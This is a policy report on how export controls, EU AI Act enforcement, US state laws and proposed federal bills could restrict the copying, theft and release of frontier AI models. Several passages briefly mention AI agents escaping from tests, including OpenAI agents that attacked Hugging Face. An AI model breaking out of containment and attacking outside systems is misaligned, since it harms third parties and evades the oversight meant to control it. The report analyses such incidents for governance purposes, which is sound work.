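Distillation is legal in itself, so a case against a developer depends on how it got the other model's answers. A customer that violates OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms by training a competing model breaks a contract, but an American company would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company with few assets in the United States.

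Breaking a website's terms is probably not criminal hacking after *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. Using a stolen password is a much clearer violation. Trade secret law allows people to study a product they obtained honestly, but not to get secrets through deception. A court would still have to decide whether a model's abilities are secret when every customer can see them. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that either law is enough against large state-backed campaigns.

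The executive branch can also punish a company without going to court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert copying that amounts to theft. An Entity List designation would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software. It might not stop an American developer from letting the company use its models remotely, because the law is unsettled on whether remote use is an export. BIS put Z.ai on the list under its earlier name, Zhipu, in January 2025, and according to the September advisory, the company later copied American models.

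Sanctions could ban the service too. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also recommends considering the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which authorizes sanctions for serious trade secret theft.

In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for a more specific bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess these campaigns, publish a list of the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the bill's definition of copying relies heavily on violations of terms of service. A developer writes its own terms, so it could partly decide what conduct exposes a foreign company to sanctions.

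All these measures apply after the copying has happened. American developers already try to block users in China, and the transfer stations exist to get around those blocks. A license requirement would give developers and honest resellers another reason to check their customers, but would not help them recognize a false identity.

### Stolen weights

A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Someone could copy it in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

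*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes 38 ways to attack an AI developer, from bribing employees to tampering with equipment. It defines five levels of security, and Nevo and colleagues thought the highest, meant to stop the most capable governments, was not yet achievable. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated governments.

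In the best-known cases, an outsider and an employee got past a developer's defenses, but neither is known to have taken model weights. In 2023 a hacker read employees' discussions on an internal OpenAI forum but reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centers while he worked with Chinese companies.

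Trusted recipients can leak weights too. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online.

A license requirement does little to prevent theft because a thief would not apply for a license. Hacking and economic espionage are already crimes, so an export violation would add another charge, with little effect if the thief lives in a country that will not extradite. Export law can help indirectly by making companies protect model weights, as the security conditions under the repealed 4E091 entry were meant to do.

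### Americans and stolen accounts

An export order does not stop Americans from using a model, including those who want to attack a hospital's computers. Under the EAR, an organization is foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States, according to Harvard Law Review. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is therefore generally not a foreign person, though its Chinese employees may be.

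In June this gap had no practical effect because Anthropic had to shut out everyone. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can separate Americans from foreigners, the gap may matter next time, because a similar order would leave an American criminal's account open.

An informal limit such as OpenAI's list for GPT-5.6 can shut out Americans too, but criminals may still get in through an approved customer's account. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a customer's API key, the code that lets software use a model, and attacked other organizations with it for about three weeks. A nationality check or a list of partners might not have stopped them, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer.

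The hackers in that report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the harmful cyber tasks its strongest models will do. Those safeguards may be part of the reason, but criminals had also had much less time with Fable 5, and few organizations could use Mythos. The cases show that models neither covered by the June order nor restricted to the list of trusted partners were already good enough to cause serious damage.

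### Use inside the company

A developer can use its best model for months before anyone outside the company sees it, or never release it. The model can write the company's software and help train its successor. An unreleased model can also cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Export law places few limits on a model if its weights stay in the United States and only Americans use them. It may apply to foreign employees, as the June letter did, but BIS can exempt them, and a model can work without any employee's direct involvement. The developer could also keep the model to itself and sell the model's output, such as a program or a chip design, to customers abroad. It would then need a license only if that product required one.

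Most informal limits concern customers. Under the June executive order, a developer that never plans a release has no date to work toward. The September accord calls for monitoring but does not limit how a company may use its own model.

### The European Union's dual-use rules

The EU controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821, which counts sending software or technology electronically out of the EU, or making it available online to people outside, as an export. A company in Paris that sends model weights to Toronto could therefore be exporting them. But exporters normally need a license only for items on the EU's control list, and the 2025 version has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.

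National authorities issue the licenses and can also restrict some unlisted items. They can require a license if an item could help make weapons of mass destruction or serve a military use in a country under an arms embargo. The regulation also lets a member state control unlisted items for public security or human rights reasons. France could use that power to stop a French developer from sending model weights abroad. The power would not extend to publishing the weights if France treated published weights as outside the rules, as the EU list does for technology and software in the public domain.

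Remote use is harder to cover, because a developer that answers a customer's question through a hosted model has not obviously made the software available. The regulation separately controls technical assistance, including advice given electronically, when it relates to listed items and certain weapons or military uses. A model that helped a foreign engineer repair a controlled missile part might fall under that rule, but ordinary questions would not. The EU also has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a developer in Paris does not usually need a license to let a Canadian employee who lives there work on its weights.

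### Wassenaar without agreement

A common control list would make it harder for a buyer refused in one country to buy from another. The Wassenaar Arrangement maintains such a list, but it has struggled to add new technologies since Russia, a member that can block any entry, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even if members agreed on an entry, each would still make its own licensing decisions, and China is not a member.

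Model weights would be difficult to add even without Russia. When members consider a new entry, they ask whether they can describe the item clearly, whether countries outside the group already supply it, and whether they can control its export effectively. Training compute doesn't describe a model's abilities well, Chinese companies supply strong models, and anyone can copy published weights.

Some members have adopted controls without waiting for consensus. In 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, with a license exception for countries that adopted similar rules. In 2025 the European Commission added many of the same items to the EU list, along with some advanced computing chips. A few countries could agree on similar controls for model weights, but this would help only if they included every country with a leading developer.

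### What China keeps at home

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. A company that wants to transfer a restricted technology must get preliminary approval before serious negotiations, then a license for the signed contract. In August 2020 the government added technology for personalized recommendations and for some AI systems that interact with people to the catalogue. The change gave Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm to an American buyer.

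China's technology export rules can also affect companies that have moved abroad. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore, complied with those rules.

So far this system has hindered the sale of companies and algorithms more than the publication of models. Chinese developers have kept releasing strong open-weight models, which help them win users abroad. The Chinese government could decide that the best models are too valuable to give away, which would lengthen the open-weight lag far more than another American restriction on American models.

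### Allied reactions to the June order

Foreign politicians mostly treated the June order as a warning about dependence on the United States. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, who said a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight." Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost access to Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it, but they could lose a model they had used for years in the same way.

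Some of the policies linked to the order came before it. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package, which covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. The week before the reaction, Canada released a national AI strategy that promised more choice of AI tools. The order strengthened the case for these plans. New data centers and models will take years to build.

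Companies can act sooner. HSF Kramer advises those that rely on American models to review their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access. In June, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, so a company would need to have a substitute ready. An open-weight model running on the company's own computers is an obvious choice, because no developer or government can switch it off remotely.

The best open models are largely Chinese, and some are cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. A European bank worried about another American order may therefore keep a Chinese model as a backup. European governments would prefer a European model, but its developer would probably train it on Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export law.

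## Standing rules for the release of models

In June 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could look up the conditions its new model had to meet before public release. Under a standing rule, a legislature or agency publishes those conditions in advance and applies them to every developer that meets the rule's criteria. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, though some proposals in Washington would.

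### What the EU can do to a model

According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has that risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the repealed American rule on model weights.

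A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. It can then release the model without waiting for the Commission to answer.

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and it would normally use them in this order:

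1. It asks the developer for documents and information by a set date.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it suspects a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. The developer has to give them access.
3. The Commission requests measures. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows it to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there binding.
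4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The "request" in the third step is enforceable, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for refusing it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the regulation that sets out these procedures, in force since August 10, 2026. The company can also challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

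The Commission can therefore take a model off the European market, though probably only after people have started using it. The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

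On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about AI agents that had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, which is a problem for any rule that depends on self-reporting.

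The Act's coverage of models still in testing is also disputed. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That reading makes practical sense, but it stretches a law whose duties mostly depend on someone placing a model on the market. A developer facing a fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

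By late November, the Commission's only public step had been to ask questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urging EU leaders to support the full range of measures, including removal from the market.

### State laws that demand disclosure

The American state laws are weaker. Pillsbury describes the California and New York laws as imposing governance, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers.

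| Law | Main demand | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes, mainly by restricting or withdrawing a model already on the market |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No |
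| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 | No |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law leaves out that ban.

SB 53 can indirectly restrict model releases. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so if the framework promises to withhold a model with certain abilities, releasing that model breaks the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

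### The power to block

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger power on June 10, two days before Commerce restricted his company's models. He wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, as Rozenshtein quotes him. He also wanted protection against political favoritism. He compared the system to the inspections aircraft pass before entering service, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

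Anthropic (2026) published the detailed version, which is less strict than the comparison suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to hire an independent evaluator to examine four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

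A government agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use.

Under Anthropic's plan, a developer with a clean record could release a new model before any outsider had judged it, because the evaluator mainly reviews risk reports that come out every six months and the finding of catastrophic risk concerns models "as deployed". Aircraft inspectors, by contrast, approve a design before it carries passengers.

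Anthropic suggests several limits on the agency's power. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing a penalty itself, or it might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. It should also hold equally capable models to the same standard. These limits would have made the June order very difficult to issue, because Commerce would have needed more than Amazon's report of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards and would have had to explain why it left GPT-5.5 alone. They also suit Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court and had reason to distrust official discretion.

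On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open* that the rules should depend on a model's capabilities and cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. He also wants common standards for when development should slow or stop.

OpenAI's earlier blueprint, from June, would require the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, to evaluate a model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that CAISI could not block the model and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. OpenAI would have to accept testing but would keep the final decision on release, which would have dealt with Sam Altman's complaint about officials choosing GPT-5.6's customers.

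### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to a license. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would review covered models before their first release and after substantial changes, looking for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

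The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mostly on audits and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Internal use is a large gap in export law and in most voluntary limits, so the power to suspend it would be a real addition.

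A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not have covered that attack, because the agents broke out of a test and were using an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to other people.

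A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, barring the release of "superintelligence" and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, which some current models might already have.

None of these bills had passed by early December 2026, and all of them will expire when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic House majority at 259 seats or more, well short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto by President Trump if every member votes. A release rule will therefore probably need his support or many Republican votes.

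BIS could act without Congress, for instance through its temporary 0Y521 listing. But by early December, weeks after removing its only entry for model weights, it had announced no plan for a published control on models.

### The case against permission

Opponents argue that preclearance would delay useful products while foreign competitors kept working. After the June order, the R Street Institute warned of "regulatory paralysis" and described the order as the mandatory preclearance that the president's executive order had promised to avoid. A good statute could supply the criteria and notice missing from the June order, but it would not remove the delay.

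A 60-day review would use up about half of a four-month lead over open-weight models, or more than a quarter of a seven-month lead. During the review, companies and hospitals could not use the new model to find flaws in their own software. A shorter review would reduce the delay, but testers may miss more.

Another objection is that large developers can afford reviews that would put a smaller rival out of business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Fortune (2026) reports a similar suspicion about OpenAI, which asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

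The revenue and spending thresholds address part of this objection, since a start-up would usually fall below them. The objection still applies to a company that has just grown past them. OpenAI can keep selling an older model while officials examine its new one, but a newcomer with only one good model earns little until the review ends. The thresholds also create a gap, because a small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and not be covered by the rule.

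The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, mainly wants one national standard instead of many state laws. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in March that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge" (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). His warning is reasonable if courts treat a model's answers as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue fits that ruling well. A fixed deadline would also help the American AI Security Act meet it, but the bill would still make the developer wait.

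### Five points of comparison

| | EU AI Act | Anthropic's plan | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act's emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A systemic-risk model on the EU market | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of catastrophic risk | First release or a substantial change | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Decision-maker | The Commission | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The NSA, under Commerce's rules | The Commerce Secretary |
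| Deadline | None for an evaluation | Risk reports every six months; fast-track lawsuits possible | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | None before acting |
| Appeal | A hearing before any fine, then the EU's courts | Expedited court review | Ordinary court review, unless the final law limits it | Ordinary court review, unless the final law limits it |
| Foreign users | A restriction covers everyone in the EU | Same limits for all users | Everyone waits for the release | A suspension can cover everyone |

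None of these designs depends on a user's nationality (last row), which is their biggest difference from export law. A developer could therefore comply without checking users' citizenship, but an American restriction would also apply to Americans.

### One model, two procedures

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force and an American developer has finished a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The developer wants to release it in Europe and the United States on April 1.

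| Date | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The previous autumn | The developer learns that training will pass 10^25 operations and has two weeks to tell the Commission | The NSA's review has not begun |
| March 1 | The developer and outside experts test the model | The developer gives the NSA access, with its test results and release plans |
| March 31 | The developer completes its risk report | The NSA makes recommendations or extends its review |
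| April 1 | The developer may release the model | The developer may release it if it has carried out any recommendations; otherwise it waits |
| April 30 | The model has been available for a month | The extended review ends, and the developer may release the model if the NSA has not finished |

If the NSA recommended a stronger filter on March 31, the developer could install it and release the model a few days late. In Europe, the developer would decide for itself whether the existing filter was good enough, and would risk a fine if it judged wrongly.

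Suppose that on May 10 a researcher finds a way around the safeguards. The AI Office could demand information by a date it chose, then evaluate the model. If it found a serious and substantiated concern, the developer might offer a better filter, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. If the developer offered nothing, the Commission could ask it to withdraw the model. The evaluation has no deadline, so the process could take months.

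The NSA's review would already be over, and it would not start again until the developer substantially changed the model. An earlier review might have missed the weakness, as CAISI's testing of Fable 5 apparently missed the gap that Amazon found. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model if the danger met the high standard of an imminent catastrophe. Without that law, Commerce would have to persuade the developer to act or send it another is-informed letter.
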